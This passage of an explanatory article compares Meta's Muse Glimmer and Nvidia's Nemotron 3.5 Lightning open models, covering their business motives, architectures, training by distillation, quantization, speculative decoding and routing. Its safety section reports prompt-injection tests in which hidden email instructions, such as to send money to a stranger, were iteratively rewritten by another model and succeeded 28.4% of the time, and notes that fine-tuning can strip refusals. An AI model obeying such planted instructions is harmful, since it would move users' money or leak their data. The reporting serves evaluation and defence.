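Zuckerberg and Amodei thus agreed about chips, but Nvidia's interests on that issue differ from Meta's. Quartz says Huang has consistently advocated wider access to foreign markets for American companies.

If Amodei is right that distillation has helped Chinese developers, it could also help American open developers if the rules allowed it. That gives Meta a practical reason to defend the technique, although Meta distilled Muse Glimmer from its own model, and nobody disputes its right to do that.

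### What the companies gain from open models

Nvidia earns its money from the chips that run AI. According to 张, much of the demand comes from a few large customers, such as OpenAI, Microsoft and SpaceX, which are increasingly working on their own chips. Free models let many more businesses run AI themselves, and those businesses need hardware. Anastasios Angelopoulos, the chief executive of Arena, told The Information that Nvidia benefits no matter which company makes a good open model.

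That would explain why Nvidia likes open models, but not why it builds them. One reason is chip design. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads deep learning research at Nvidia, has said the company must train models itself to learn what future hardware needs, such as how precisely a chip should store numbers. According to Turing Post's summary of his interview, Nvidia can't just ask competitors because they guard this knowledge too closely.

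Nvidia also hopes that developers who build on Nemotron will produce models suited to its chips rather than to those of China's growing chip industry, according to Gizmodo. Its executives said that they were competing with other open models, not with proprietary ones. The Decoder cites reports that DeepSeek had trained a new model entirely on chips from the Chinese technology company Huawei, which, if true, might lead more developers to switch to Huawei. Nvidia's reasons for competing with Chinese models are therefore partly about selling chips. It can profit from a Qwen model that runs on its hardware, but it could lose customers if a popular model is designed around Huawei's chips.

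Meta's income comes mostly from advertising, which brought in $59.36 billion in a single quarter, so it has less to lose from giving weights away than OpenAI or Anthropic, which depend on selling access to models. PPC Land noted the advertising figure and pointed out that the word "advertising" does not appear in Zuckerberg's essay. *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model*, a New York Times article reprinted in the Oman Observer, reports that Meta turned to closed development after falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic. An open model offered Meta a way to repair its reputation and win back developers without having to beat the best closed models.

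Meta could also gain political support. TechCentral.ie observed that flexible American rules on open models would help Meta compete with OpenAI and Anthropic as well as its Chinese competitors. Alongside the essay, Zuckerberg announced a fund, with an initial $1 billion, for the communities around Meta's data centres, and gave Meta's board the power to approve safety criteria for new models. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) interpreted the fund as an attempt to calm local opposition to the data centres.

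These statements are good evidence of what Meta and Nvidia wanted from the government and from customers, but weaker evidence of what their executives believed. Zuckerberg was asking for looser rules on data and distillation, so he had a reason to stress foreign advantages even if American open models were just as good. Huang's praise for Chinese models helped his case against a ban. A company's silence about its weaknesses is just as hard to interpret, because companies rarely mention them in a product launch, though Moonshot did with K3. Even a frank admission of weakness would show only what an executive thought.

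Later in August, Nvidia agreed to pay $6 billion to license the software that the startup Poolside uses to develop models, and to hire 109 of its staff, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia pays Poolside $6bn to license its model factory*. Poolside had promoted its Laguna model as the West's answer to DeepSeek and Qwen. PYMNTS's *Nvidia Pays $6 Billion to License Poolside AI Model-Development Software* reported that Poolside told its investors that the deal was not an acquisition, and that to keep competing in open models alone it would have needed more Nvidia hardware than it could get.

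Nvidia had been preparing for longer than that. 박 reported that in March, four months before K3, it set up the Nemotron Coalition, a group of companies including Mistral and Thinking Machines Lab that share training data and help with model design and testing. According to 张, by April Nvidia had also committed $28 billion over several years to renting computing power from cloud companies, about three times the figure a year earlier. That money may not all go to Nemotron.

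Spending this much is strong evidence that Nvidia means to compete for the lead in open models. It is weaker evidence of why Nvidia wants to, since a better Nemotron would help sell chips whether or not China was ahead, and Nvidia had not publicly explained the Poolside fee when the deal became known. The agreement also came about two weeks after Lightning's release, so it is better evidence of Nvidia's plans for larger models than of its reasons for building a small one.

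## How Muse Glimmer works and runs on one computer

Zuckerberg's essay never mentioned Muse Glimmer, but the model's design makes its purpose fairly clear. Meta's engineers set a memory limit of 32 GB, which they considered the practical ceiling for consumer hardware, and looked for the most capable agent that would fit. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (Abtahizadeh, Aghamelu, Ahmed et al., 2026), Meta's technical report of 26 October, compares the model with two others of about the same size, Google's Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B.

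### The text decoder and the image encoder

Muse Glimmer has about 29.6 billion parameters. About 27.8 billion are in a text decoder, which reads and writes tokens, and 1.8 billion are in an image encoder, which converts images into a form the decoder can process. The model accepts text and images but produces only text.

Most of the decoder's parameters, about 25.2 billion, are in 52 layers that process the text one after another. Of the rest, 1.34 billion turn each token into a list of 6,656 numbers before the first layer, and another 1.34 billion turn the last layer's output into a score for each of the 202,048 tokens in the vocabulary. The program running the model uses those scores to choose the next token. The decoder is dense, so it uses every parameter in the 52 layers to process each token.

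Each layer includes a step called attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. For every token, the layer computes a "key", which it uses to calculate how relevant that token is to later ones, and a "value", which holds the information to pass on. The computer stores these keys and values in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. The cache grows with the length of the text, and it can become very large for agents because they read long files and the output of many tools.

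Meta kept it small in two ways. A layer normally runs attention in many parallel units, called heads, and in Muse Glimmer 32 heads share only two sets of keys and values. Most layers also look back no further than the latest 2,048 tokens. Only every fourth layer, or 13 of the 52, covers the entire text, according to PyTorch's *Fast, On Device Agentic AI with Muse Glimmer on ExecuTorch* (2026).

Each key and each value consists of 128 numbers of two bytes each, so one token needs 52 layers × 2 sets × 2 (a key and a value) × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 53,248 bytes, or 52 KiB. Raschka's *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes* gives the same figure, compared with 64 KiB for Qwen3.6 27B and 840 KiB for Gemma 4 31B. At that rate, a text of 131,072 tokens would take up 6.5 GiB, but it takes about 1.7 GiB because 39 of the layers keep only the latest 2,048 tokens. Gemma 4 also limits how far most of its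 layers look back, so its disadvantage in a long session is smaller than you would expect from the 840 KiB figure.

Muse Glimmer's context length, the amount of text and images it can take into account at once, is 131,072 tokens. Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 support twice as much. Raschka thought Muse Glimmer's limit was reasonable but perhaps a little short for agents.

The image encoder divides a picture into squares of 14 by 14 pixels, processes them through 50 layers, and merges each group of four neighbouring squares into one visual token. A picture of 448 by 448 pixels becomes 1,024 squares and then 256 tokens. Larger pictures can take up to 4,096 tokens each, and 32 pictures at that maximum would fill the whole context, which matters for an agent that operates a computer by looking at screenshots. Meta took the encoder from its earlier research and left its weights unchanged while training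 the decoder. The model can also process video as a series of still frames, but Meta did not optimize it for that.

### Why Meta chose a dense model

Most of the large Chinese open-weight models are mixtures of experts, and so is Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. Meta tested that design before rejecting it. It trained three series of progressively larger models, one dense and two with experts, and measured how well each predicted text for a given amount of computing time. One of the expert designs used an eighth of its experts at a time, and the other used a sixteenth. The full-sized version of each design had to fit in 32 GB.

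The dense design was 2 to 2.5 times as efficient, reaching the same quality of prediction with half the training computation or less. In a data centre with plenty of memory, a developer can make up for the small number of active parameters in a mixture of experts by adding more experts. A 32 GB graphics card has no room for more experts, so a model that uses only a fraction of its weights for each token wastes scarce memory.

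This result concerns training efficiency and holds for Meta's memory limit and training budget. A dense model is slower to run because the computer has to read all the weights for every token, so Meta had to find another way to make Muse Glimmer fast.

### Pre-training on Muse Spark's probabilities

Pre-training is the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of web pages, computer code and other material. Normally, the model learns at each position only from the token that actually came next. Meta instead used logit distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from all the tokens that a larger "teacher" model, in this case Muse Spark, predicts are likely to come next. Logits are the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens, which a standard formula converts into probabilities.

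Suppose the text so far is "She poured the coffee into a", and only three continuations are possible.

| Next token | Teacher's probability | Student's probability before the update | Student's probability after the update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cup | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| mug | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| glass | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| KL divergence from the teacher | 0 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The training program measures the student's error with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's, the usual form is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all the tokens. Before the update, this gives 0.7 ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.3), which is about 0.39 − 0.08 − 0.11 = 0.20. The divergence is zero only when the student matches the teacher exactly. Training changes each of the student's scores in proportion to p − q, so here it raises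 "cup" by 0.3 units and lowers "mug" by 0.1 and "glass" by 0.2.

Suppose the next word in the original text was "mug". Ordinary training uses a loss called cross-entropy, which is −ln(q) for the actual next token, here −ln(0.30) = 1.20. Training on this loss would raise the probability of "mug" and lower that of both alternatives, even though "cup" is the more likely word. The student would need many more examples to learn how common each word is. The teacher's probabilities contain that information at every position, so distillation can teach the student more from the same text.

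While Muse Spark was in pre-training, Meta recorded the 256 highest of its 202,048 scores for each position. For the first 95% of Muse Glimmer's pre-training, the KL divergence was the only loss. Without the missing scores, the student gets no guidance about unlikely tokens, which introduces a small bias. Meta therefore used ordinary cross-entropy on the real text for the last 5%. It then averaged the weights from four points near the end of the run, and the averaged model predicted text better than the final version alone.

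These details are further evidence that Kimi K3 did not prompt the project. Muse Glimmer's training data ends on 4 January 2026, so if its teacher was the Muse Spark that Meta launched in April, Meta was already recording material for a student model before that launch.

The method also differs from what American officials accused Moonshot of doing. A company that can use a competitor's closed model only through an API usually receives the text of the answers and few or none of the underlying scores. Meta owned both models, so it could record whatever scores it wanted.

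### Mid-training, imitation and practice

Two shorter stages, which Meta calls mid-training, prepared the model for work as an agent. In the first, Meta added artificial data, including worked solutions to problems. In the second, it extended the context from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens and added records of agents using tools. Meta used cross-entropy in this stage because the teacher's scores were less reliable on long, unfamiliar material.

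Real records of people's assistants at work are hard to collect in large numbers, so Meta generated many of its own. A language model invented a person with an age, home region, personality and job, then gave them 10 to 14 contacts and weeks of emails, calendar entries and documents. Meta then generated tasks that fitted this person's life and a checklist for judging success. An AI agent attempted the tasks in simulated versions of common apps. Meta removed attempts that failed or in which the agent made up facts. If a successful attempt included a bad tool call, Meta kept the attempt but did not train on that call.

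Meta then used supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate good examples. People wrote some of the examples, and some came from the artificial lives. Others were attempts from Muse Spark's own training that had earned high rewards. Meta discarded examples that mentioned Muse Spark by name, so that Muse Glimmer would not introduce itself as Muse Spark.

A student model trained only to imitate good examples gets little practice in recovering from mistakes, but an agent that goes wrong at step 3 of a task must still carry out step 4. Meta addressed this with on-policy distillation. Muse Glimmer, the student, wrote its own attempt at a task, and Muse Spark, the teacher, then supplied its probabilities for the next token at each point in that attempt. If Muse Glimmer had searched the wrong folder, for example, Muse Spark might give a high probability to searching again and a low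 one to inventing an answer. This could teach Muse Glimmer what to do after the errors it typically makes.

The last method was reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and becomes more likely to repeat what earned high rewards. The rewards came from automatic checks, success at the task and models of human preferences. Abtahizadeh and colleagues found that reinforcement learning worked better after on-policy distillation than directly after supervised fine-tuning.

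Meta also used reinforcement learning to teach the model four levels of effort by penalizing long reasoning more heavily at the lower levels. Users can choose a level but cannot switch reasoning off. On MMLU-ProX, a test of knowledge in 29 languages, more effort brought steeply diminishing returns.

| Reasoning level | Correct answers | Tokens per answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 76.9% | 557 |
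| Medium | 79.3% | 1,180 |
| High | 80.1% | 2,453 |
| Extra high | 80.0% | 3,397 |

Competition mathematics benefited far more. On the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the score rose from 69.7% at the low level to 94.7% at the high level.

Muse Spark contributed to nearly every stage of training, so Meta could not have built Muse Glimmer in this way without a much stronger closed model. Comparing only open models leaves out this advantage of American companies. It also lets Meta influence how good its open models become, since Meta decides which teacher to use and when to release the student.

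### Fitting the weights into memory

Thirty billion weights take about 60 GB at the usual 16 bits (two bytes) each, nearly twice Meta's limit, and about 15 GB at 4 bits. The computer also needs memory for the KV cache.

Four bits can represent only 16 different values. To quantize a small group of weights between −0.8 and 0.7, a program could allow the values −0.8, −0.7 and so on up to 0.7. A weight of 0.234 would become 0.2, with an error of 0.034. The file stores a 4-bit code for each weight, plus a scale for the group that sets the spacing between values. One rounding error hardly matters, but billions of them can change what the model writes.

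Some parts of a model tolerate these errors better than others, so Meta used more bits where they helped most. It produced two versions, the smaller of which follows a popular recipe for llama.cpp, a free program for running models on personal computers. For the larger one, Meta divided the decoder into 418 parts and ran an evolutionary search, which tries many ways of distributing the bits and keeps improving on the best. The goal was to keep the model's probabilities as close as possible to the original's within a set amount of memory. The resulting version stores 51 parts at 4 bits, 130 at 5 bits and 237 at 6 bits.

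| Version of the decoder | Size | Intended graphics memory | Total with image encoder and drafter | Average accuracy on 15 benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full precision | 55.7 GB | 64 GB | not given | 75.7% |
| Larger quantized version | 19.7 GB | 32 GB | about 23 GB | 75.6% |
| Smaller quantized version | 16.8 GB | 24 GB | about 20 GB | 74.8% |

The full-precision size and the accuracy figures come from the technical report. The other sizes and the memory needs come from Meta's model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*. The drafter is a small extra model that speeds up text generation. Meta describes both quantized versions as approximately 4-bit, which understates the larger one. Divided among the decoder's 27.8 billion weights, 19.7 GB comes to 5.7 bits per weight, and 16.8 GB comes to 4.8.

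On the model card, Meta reported that accuracy across 15 benchmarks fell by an average of 0.2% for the larger version and 1.0% for the smaller. These losses are small for a size reduction of about two-thirds, but an average can hide a larger loss on one benchmark, and Meta did not publish the separate results. Quantization can also make a model reason at greater length, which would cancel out some of the benefit, but Meta found no significant increase in length.

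Running Muse Glimmer on one computer still requires a fairly expensive one. LMSYS's *SGLang Adds Day-0 Support for Muse Glimmer* (2026) lists Apple's Mac mini and MacBook Pro, Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card and Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI. LM Studio's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a download page for a popular desktop app, lists a minimum of 26 GB of system memory, so a laptop with 16 GB cannot hold even the smaller version.

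Adapting the model takes more powerful hardware than running it. Light fine-tuning trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The practical minimum for this is one Nvidia H100 data-centre card with 80 GB of memory, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Retraining all the weights takes eight of these cards.

Meta released the full-precision weights, the quantized versions and the drafter under the Apache 2.0 licence. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, welcomed this as an improvement on the "janky" Llama licences. Meta has not released the training data, which it describes only in general terms as public material, data from other companies and information from its own products and services. Muse Glimmer is therefore open-weight, although Meta calls it open source.

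### Speculative decoding and speed

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the computer must read the decoder's weights from memory. On an RTX 5090, the smaller version of Muse Glimmer writes 74.9 tokens per second, so the computer reads more than a terabyte of weights every second. The processor could do much more arithmetic, but it is idle much of the time because the weights have not arrived.

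Speculative decoding puts this spare capacity to use. It relies on the fact that a model can check several tokens at once almost as quickly as it can write one, because it reads the weights only once for all of them. Muse Glimmer comes with a drafter, a small model of five layers that guesses what the main model will write. The process has four steps:

1. The main model writes a token.
2. The drafter proposes the next 15 tokens in a single pass, using some of the main model's internal calculations as a guide.
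3. The main model processes all 15 proposals together and works out what it would have written at each position.
4. The program keeps the proposals up to the first disagreement, puts the main model's own choice there and discards the rest. Then the drafter starts again from that point.

Suppose the drafter proposes "the meeting is on Tuesday at noon", but the main model would have written "Thursday". The program keeps "the meeting is on", adds "Thursday" and discards "at noon". If each word is one token, the main model has produced five tokens in one pass instead of one. "At noon" may have been right, but the drafter based it on "Tuesday".

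If the main model always picks its most probable token, the text is the same as it would have written without the drafter. Many people prefer some randomness, which requires a different rule. If the main model assigns a proposed token probability p and the drafter assigns it q, the program accepts the token with probability p/q, or always if p is larger than q. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens to which the drafter assigned a lower probability than the main model did. This keeps each token exactly as likely as it would be without the drafter, so a poor drafter reduces speed but not the quality of the text.

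| Computer | Tokens per second without the drafter | Tokens per second with the drafter | Speedup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | 74.9 | 233.4 | 3.1 times |
| Apple M5 Max | 26.6 | 50.2 | 1.9 times |
| Apple M4 Max | 23.7 | 37.8 | 1.6 times |
| Apple M5 Pro | 21.6 | 33.0 | 1.5 times |

Meta measured the first three with the smaller quantized version, averaging the drafter's results over varied prompts. The M5 Pro figures come from a single PyTorch demonstration in which the model described an image. The Macs probably gain less because they have less spare computing power for checking the drafter's proposals.

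Speeds in everyday use may differ from Meta's measurements, which were taken with the model always choosing the most probable token. Meta recommends a setting with considerable randomness, which can make the drafter's guesses less successful. Speed also depends on the kind of text. Hugging Face found the drafter especially effective for structured material such as code, where the next few tokens are often easy to guess.

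Even at 33 tokens per second, Muse Glimmer produces text faster than most people read. In that respect it is fast enough for "fluid conversation", as Meta claimed in its launch announcement, most of which was reprinted by the South African news site IT-Online. But the model reasons before it answers, so users have to wait. On the 15 benchmarks, the smaller version wrote an average of 10,774 tokens per response. At the speeds in the table, that takes about 46 seconds on the RTX 5090 and nearly five minutes on the M4 Max. In the same announcement, Meta warned that an agent that takes minutes to reply breaks the flow of work. Mac users can avoid most of the wait by choosing a lower level of effort, which reduces accuracy slightly on some tasks and greatly on others.

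### What Meta tested before release

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* contains the company's rules for its most capable models. It covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts on its own in ways that people struggle to stop. Meta rates each risk as "critical", "high", or "moderate or lower", normally based on a version of the model without safeguards. The rating determines which protections Meta must add before release.

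In its launch announcement, Meta said it had evaluated Muse Glimmer under the framework's standards and assessed it for open-weight release "across all relevant categories". According to the model card, the framework applies only to frontier models, so it did not strictly cover Muse Glimmer, which is less capable than Muse Spark. Meta assessed it anyway as a precaution and rated all three risks moderate or lower, but only the chemical and biological rating came from tests of Muse Glimmer. Meta inferred the other two because the stronger Muse Spark had received the same ratings.

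The chemical and biological tests included questions about scientific knowledge and about what to do when a laboratory procedure goes wrong. Muse Glimmer scored lower than Kimi K3 on all six that Meta listed, though sometimes only slightly. It scored 37.0% on a virology test, where K3 scored 48.0%, and 80.2% on a test of laboratory protocols, where K3 scored 81.9%. Further tests, about the obstacles that would stop a real attacker, led to the same rating. Meta concluded that the model was unlikely to make new threats possible, because its abilities were similar to those of other models its size and below those of larger open-weight models.

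The comparison with K3 is the weaker half of this argument. Muse Glimmer runs on a single graphics card, while hardly anyone can run a model as large as K3 in private, and a company that hosts K3 can watch for misuse. The comparison with Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 27B is more relevant, since anyone with the right computer could already download those models, and Gemma did better on the virology test. Even so, this reasoning allows the accepted level of risk to rise gradually, because every release becomes part of the standard for judging the next one.

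The two inferred ratings depend on what Meta measured in Muse Spark. If it rated Muse Spark without safeguards, as the framework normally requires, a weaker model should be no more dangerous. But Muse Spark ran on Meta's servers, and a comparison of capability alone does not account for the release of Muse Glimmer's weights. Under the framework, a move from closed to open release is a reason to update a model's risk report, because people can do more with weights than with an app.

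People who download the weights can also use fine-tuning to remove Muse Glimmer's refusals, which Meta trained into it to block harmful requests. Light fine-tuning needs only one data-centre card. The most useful tests of an open-weight model therefore measure what it can do once it no longer refuses. People could also train it on dangerous material to give it knowledge it lacked, and the model card describes no test of a version altered in that way.

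Meta cannot watch for such uses either. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (Meta, 2026) explains that the company monitors live traffic to Muse Spark because no evaluation is exhaustive. If it finds a problem, it can change the model for every user at once. It can do neither for Muse Glimmer, whose quantized files alone were downloaded 136,783 times from Hugging Face in one month. The Apache licence is irrevocable, and withdrawing the files would not remove existing copies.

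Some of the risks fall on users. An agent that reads email may find a message with hidden instructions, such as to send money to a stranger. Meta tested Muse Glimmer on 949 such attacks. If an attack failed, another AI model rewrote the instructions, for up to six rounds, and 28.4% of the attacks succeeded. In a separate privacy test, 49.2% of the model's helpful replies disclosed something they should have left out. These rates are high for an assistant with access to someone's messages and files. Meta recommends additional safeguards, such as asking a person to confirm any action that cannot be undone. Meta can also train a more resistant version, but every user would have to download it.

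## How Nemotron 3.5 Lightning works and why it is fast

Nemotron 3.5 Lightning is a mixture of experts, the kind of design that Meta tested and rejected for Muse Glimmer. It therefore needs as much memory as a dense model of its size but does only about a tenth of the computation for each token. Nvidia wanted a fast, cheap model for routine steps, such as calling a tool and checking the result, that a long-running agent may repeat thousands of times.

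Lightning reads and writes only text, and it uses an existing Nvidia network design. vLLM, a project that makes software for running models, wrote in a post with Nvidia's engineers that Lightning differs from Nemotron 3 only in its weights and speculative decoding methods (vLLM, 2026). According to Nvidia's *LLM Info*, a reference page on the Nemotron family, Lightning has 31,577,937,344 parameters, exactly as many as Nemotron 3 Nano. The dimensions below therefore come from Nvidia's technical report on the older model, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025).

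### One token's path through the network

The model turns each token into a list of 2,688 numbers. The list passes through 52 layers, each of which calculates an adjustment and adds it to the list. 23 Mamba-2 layers and 6 attention layers bring in information from earlier tokens. The other 23 are expert layers, which process each token separately. Most of the network alternates between Mamba-2 and expert layers. After the last layer, the model turns the list into a score for every token in its vocabulary, as Muse Glimmer does.

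A Mamba-2 layer, which Tri Dao and Albert Gu introduced in 2024, keeps a running summary of the text called its state. For each new token, it fades the old state a little, writes in some new information and reads out a result. The layer has 64 heads that do this in parallel, and the update in each head is:

Hₜ = aₜ Hₜ₋₁ + Δₜ xₜ Bₜᵀ

yₜ = Hₜ Cₜ

Here Hₜ is the state after token t, a table of 64 by 128 numbers. The 64 numbers in xₜ are the new information, and the 128 numbers in Bₜ determine where in the table it goes. Δₜ sets how strongly the layer writes the new information, and aₜ, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old state it keeps. Cₜ determines what the layer reads out as yₜ. The full version also passes part of xₜ straight to the output. The layer recalculates aₜ, Δₜ, Bₜ and Cₜ for each token.

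If one entry in the table is 10, aₜ is 0.9 and the new token contributes 2, the entry becomes 0.9 × 10 + 2 = 11. If aₜ stayed at 0.9, 35% of the original 10 would remain after ten tokens. At 0.999, 37% would remain after a thousand. Because aₜ depends on the text, training can make some heads retain information for a long time and others lose it quickly.

The state stays the same size whether the text is ten tokens long or a million. It has 64 × 64 × 128 = 524,288 numbers per layer, which comes to 23 MiB for all 23 layers at two bytes per number.

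But a fixed-size summary cannot preserve every detail. An agent may need an order number it read half a million tokens ago, and later tokens may have overwritten part of it. Attention layers keep a separate key and value for every token, so they can look the number up. NVIDIA says it kept some attention layers because of this weakness in Mamba-style models.

Each expert layer contains 128 small networks, the experts, and a router that picks six of them for each token. Two more experts, which Nvidia calls shared experts, process every token. The router gives expert i a score sᵢ between 0 and 1 and keeps the six highest. If x is the token's list of numbers, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and S(x) is the output of the shared experts, the layer calculates a weighted sum:

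y = S(x) + Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x), with gᵢ = sᵢ / Σ sⱼ

Both sums run over only the six chosen experts. This is the usual form of the formula, without a constant that scales the routed part.

If a layer has four experts and the router picks two, the four scores might be 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The router keeps the first two experts and gives them weights of 0.9/1.5 = 0.6 and 0.6/1.5 = 0.4. If they output 10 and 5 at some position in the list, their mixture is 8. If the shared experts output 3, the layer adds 11 at that position. The layer saves computation by not running the other two experts. In the real model, each layer can combine six of its 128 small experts in about 5.4 billion ways.

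### Why a million tokens are affordable

Lightning's context length is 1,048,576 tokens, eight times Muse Glimmer's. A context this long would be hard to support in a model that used attention throughout, because the model would have to store keys and values for all the earlier tokens and compare each new token with them.

Each of Lightning's attention layers stores 1 KiB per token at two bytes per number. The six attention layers together need 6 KiB per token, or 6 GiB for a full context. If Nvidia had used attention in place of the 23 Mamba-2 layers, the total would be 29 GiB. The settings that vLLM recommends for the 4-bit version also store each key and value number in one byte, which reduces the 6 GiB to 3 GiB.

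Using fewer attention layers also saves computation. When a text doubles in length, a Mamba-2 layer does twice as much work to read it, but an attention layer makes about four times as many comparisons. Lightning still has six attention layers, so very long texts take disproportionately more computation, but it makes about a fifth as many comparisons as it would with 29 attention layers.

Mamba-2 makes a million-token context practical, but it doesn't ensure that the model uses that context well. RULER is a benchmark that tests whether a model can find and combine information scattered through a long text. On its model card, NVIDIA reported that the base version of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, before fine-tuning, scored 76.9% at 256,000 tokens and 69.6% at a million. The base version of Nemotron 3 Nano scored 71.7% and 51.2%. The two models have the same architecture, so the improvement at a million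 tokens almost certainly came from better training.

Lightning still needs a lot of memory. At 16 bits per weight, it takes up 63 GB of the 80 GB on an H100 data-centre card. One H100 can handle about 256,000 tokens in that format, according to *LLM Info*, and the full million takes eight H100s or one newer B200. NVIDIA lists a million tokens as the default for the 4-bit version.

### Three billion active parameters out of thirty

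Nemotron 3.5 Lightning has 31.6 billion parameters, of which 3.2 billion are active. Nvidia rounds these figures to 30 billion and 3 billion.

| Part of the model | Parameters in memory | Parameters used for one token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 23 expert layers | 29.8 billion | 1.8 billion |
| 23 Mamba-2 layers | 0.9 billion | 0.9 billion |
| 6 attention layers | 0.1 billion | 0.1 billion |
| Output scores | 0.4 billion | 0.4 billion |
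| Table that turns tokens into numbers | 0.4 billion | one row of 2,688 |
| Total | 31.6 billion | 3.2 billion |

Almost 95% of the parameters are in the expert layers, and a token uses only about 6% of those. But the computer has to keep all the experts in memory, because the router may pick any of them for the next token. At exactly 4 bits per weight, the whole model would need 15.8 GB. A roughly 4-bit version that a user uploaded to Hugging Face takes about 23.7 GiB, because such formats store some parts more precisely. Lightning is therefore no easier to fit on a home computer than Muse Glimmer.

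Lightning should be much faster once it is loaded into memory. When a model writes for one person, its maximum speed is the memory's reading speed divided by the amount of data the computer must read per token. The table compares Lightning with a dense 30-billion-parameter model, both stored at 4 bits, on a computer that reads 1,000 GB per second.

| | Dense model | Lightning |
| --- | --- | --- |
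| Weights in memory | 15 GB | 15.8 GB |
| Weights read for each token | 15 GB | 1.6 GB |
| Upper limit on speed | 67 tokens per second | 625 tokens per second |
| Arithmetic operations for each token | about 60 billion | about 6.4 billion |

Lightning's limit is about nine times as high. The ratio would be the same on a faster computer or with 16-bit weights. Real speeds are lower for both models, because the computer also has to do the arithmetic, run the router and read stored information about earlier tokens. With a full million-token context, the keys and values take up 3.2 GB even at one byte per number, which is twice the size of the active weights. Lightning's limit on this computer would then fall to about 210 tokens per second.

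Lightning's advantage from reading fewer weights also shrinks when a server handles many requests together. With a dense model, the server can read the weights once and use them for every request in the group, but with Lightning, different requests need different experts. If the router chose at random, 32 tokens from 32 requests would need 78% of the experts in each layer, so the server would have to read most of the model. It would still do only about a tenth of the arithmetic, and that saving matters more as the group grows.

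Speculative decoding has a similar problem. Muse Glimmer can check 15 drafted tokens while reading its weights only once. If Lightning checks four tokens together, they may need up to four times as many experts as one token does. If we again assume that experts are chosen at random, the computer reads a little over twice as many weights as for a single token. Speculative decoding still makes Lightning faster if the model accepts most of the draft, but the gain is smaller than for a dense model.

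Nvidia offers three drafting methods with Lightning. Multi-token prediction uses extra parts of the model that Nvidia trained to guess several tokens ahead. DFlash is a separate small model that drafts a whole block at once, and DSpark combines block drafting with guessing one token after another. Nvidia recommends DSpark for its DGX Spark desktop computer and for servers with few simultaneous requests. As the number of requests rises, it recommends multi-token prediction with shorter and shorter drafts. For the greatest total output, vLLM recommends no speculative decoding, presumably because a busy server has little spare capacity for checking guesses.

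### Four times the speed, 30% faster tasks

Lightning can easily beat a dense model on speed because it activates fewer parameters. But many of its real competitors, including Alibaba's Qwen models of about the same size, are also mixtures of experts with about 3 billion active parameters, so its speed advantage over them has to come from something else.

The technical report on Nemotron 3 Nano has the clearest speed measurement. On a single H200 data-centre card, with 8,000 tokens of input and 16,000 of output, Nano produced 3.3 times as many tokens per second in total as Qwen3-30B-A3B and 2.2 times as many as OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Nvidia's paper on the whole family, *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), attributes this speed to the small number of attention layers. Fewer attention layers leave less to store for each conversation, so a server can fit more conversations in memory and spend less time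 rereading earlier text. Lightning inherits this advantage, though Qwen has released newer models since the comparison.

In its technical launch post, Nvidia claimed that Lightning generates output up to four times as fast as similar-sized models. It also claimed that Lightning completed 10,000 PinchBench tasks 30% faster than Qwen 3.6 35B at similar accuracy. PinchBench tests how well a model runs OpenClaw, an AI agent that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. Briski attributed the faster task completion to the faster output.

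A fourfold speedup that saves only 30% of the time may look like a contradiction, but writing tokens is only part of what an agent does. It also reads files and web pages, runs programs and waits for other computers to respond. Suppose a task takes 100 seconds with the slower model, of which 40 go on writing tokens. If the new model writes four times as fast and everything else stays the same, the writing takes 10 seconds and the task takes 70:

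60 + 40/4 = 70 seconds

If writing takes 40 seconds of a 100-second task, a model that writes four times as fast finishes in 70 seconds, which is 30% less time. Even a model that wrote instantly would need 60 seconds. More generally, if writing takes up a share f of the original time, a fourfold speedup reduces the total to 1 − 0.75f of the original. "30% faster" could also mean 30% more tasks in the same time. Each task would then take 77% as long, and with the same fourfold speedup, writing would account for about 31% of the original time.

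The calculation shows that both claims can be true, but it does not show how Qwen actually spent its time. Lightning may also write more tokens than Qwen to finish the same task. If writing took 80 of Qwen's 100 seconds and Lightning needed 2.5 times as many tokens, Lightning's total would again be 20 + 80 × 2.5/4 = 70 seconds. Lightning may also write less than four times as fast as Qwen 3.6, since "up to" four times is the best case among similar models.

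vLLM's post gives the same factor of four for throughput, which is something different. Output speed is how fast one user receives text, while throughput is the total a server produces for everyone. A server can often increase its throughput by taking on more requests at once, which makes each user wait longer. A business that runs thousands of agents would care most about throughput, and someone with a single assistant on a desktop computer would care about output speed.

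The PinchBench figure is the more useful of the two for choosing an agent's model, because it measures finished work. But Nvidia ran the test itself. Its launch post gives an accuracy of 86%, while on the model card NVIDIA (2026) reported 85.4% for the 16-bit version and 83.4% for the 4-bit version, the one most people would run at home.

### Switchyard and LangChain's routing test

Nvidia built Lightning to work alongside a stronger model, and something has to decide which of them handles each step. NeMo Switchyard, an open-source library that Nvidia released on the same day, does this for any mixture of open and closed models. It receives an agent's request, sends it to one of the models, translates between the formats of different providers, and records which model it chose and why. NVIDIA describes several ways to make the choice:

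- A language model acts as a judge, reads the request and assigns it to a model, which then keeps the rest of the session.
- A stage router looks at the agent's recent use of tools. Serious errors or long, fruitless exploration send the next step to the stronger model, while steady editing, especially after tests have passed, sends it to the cheaper one.
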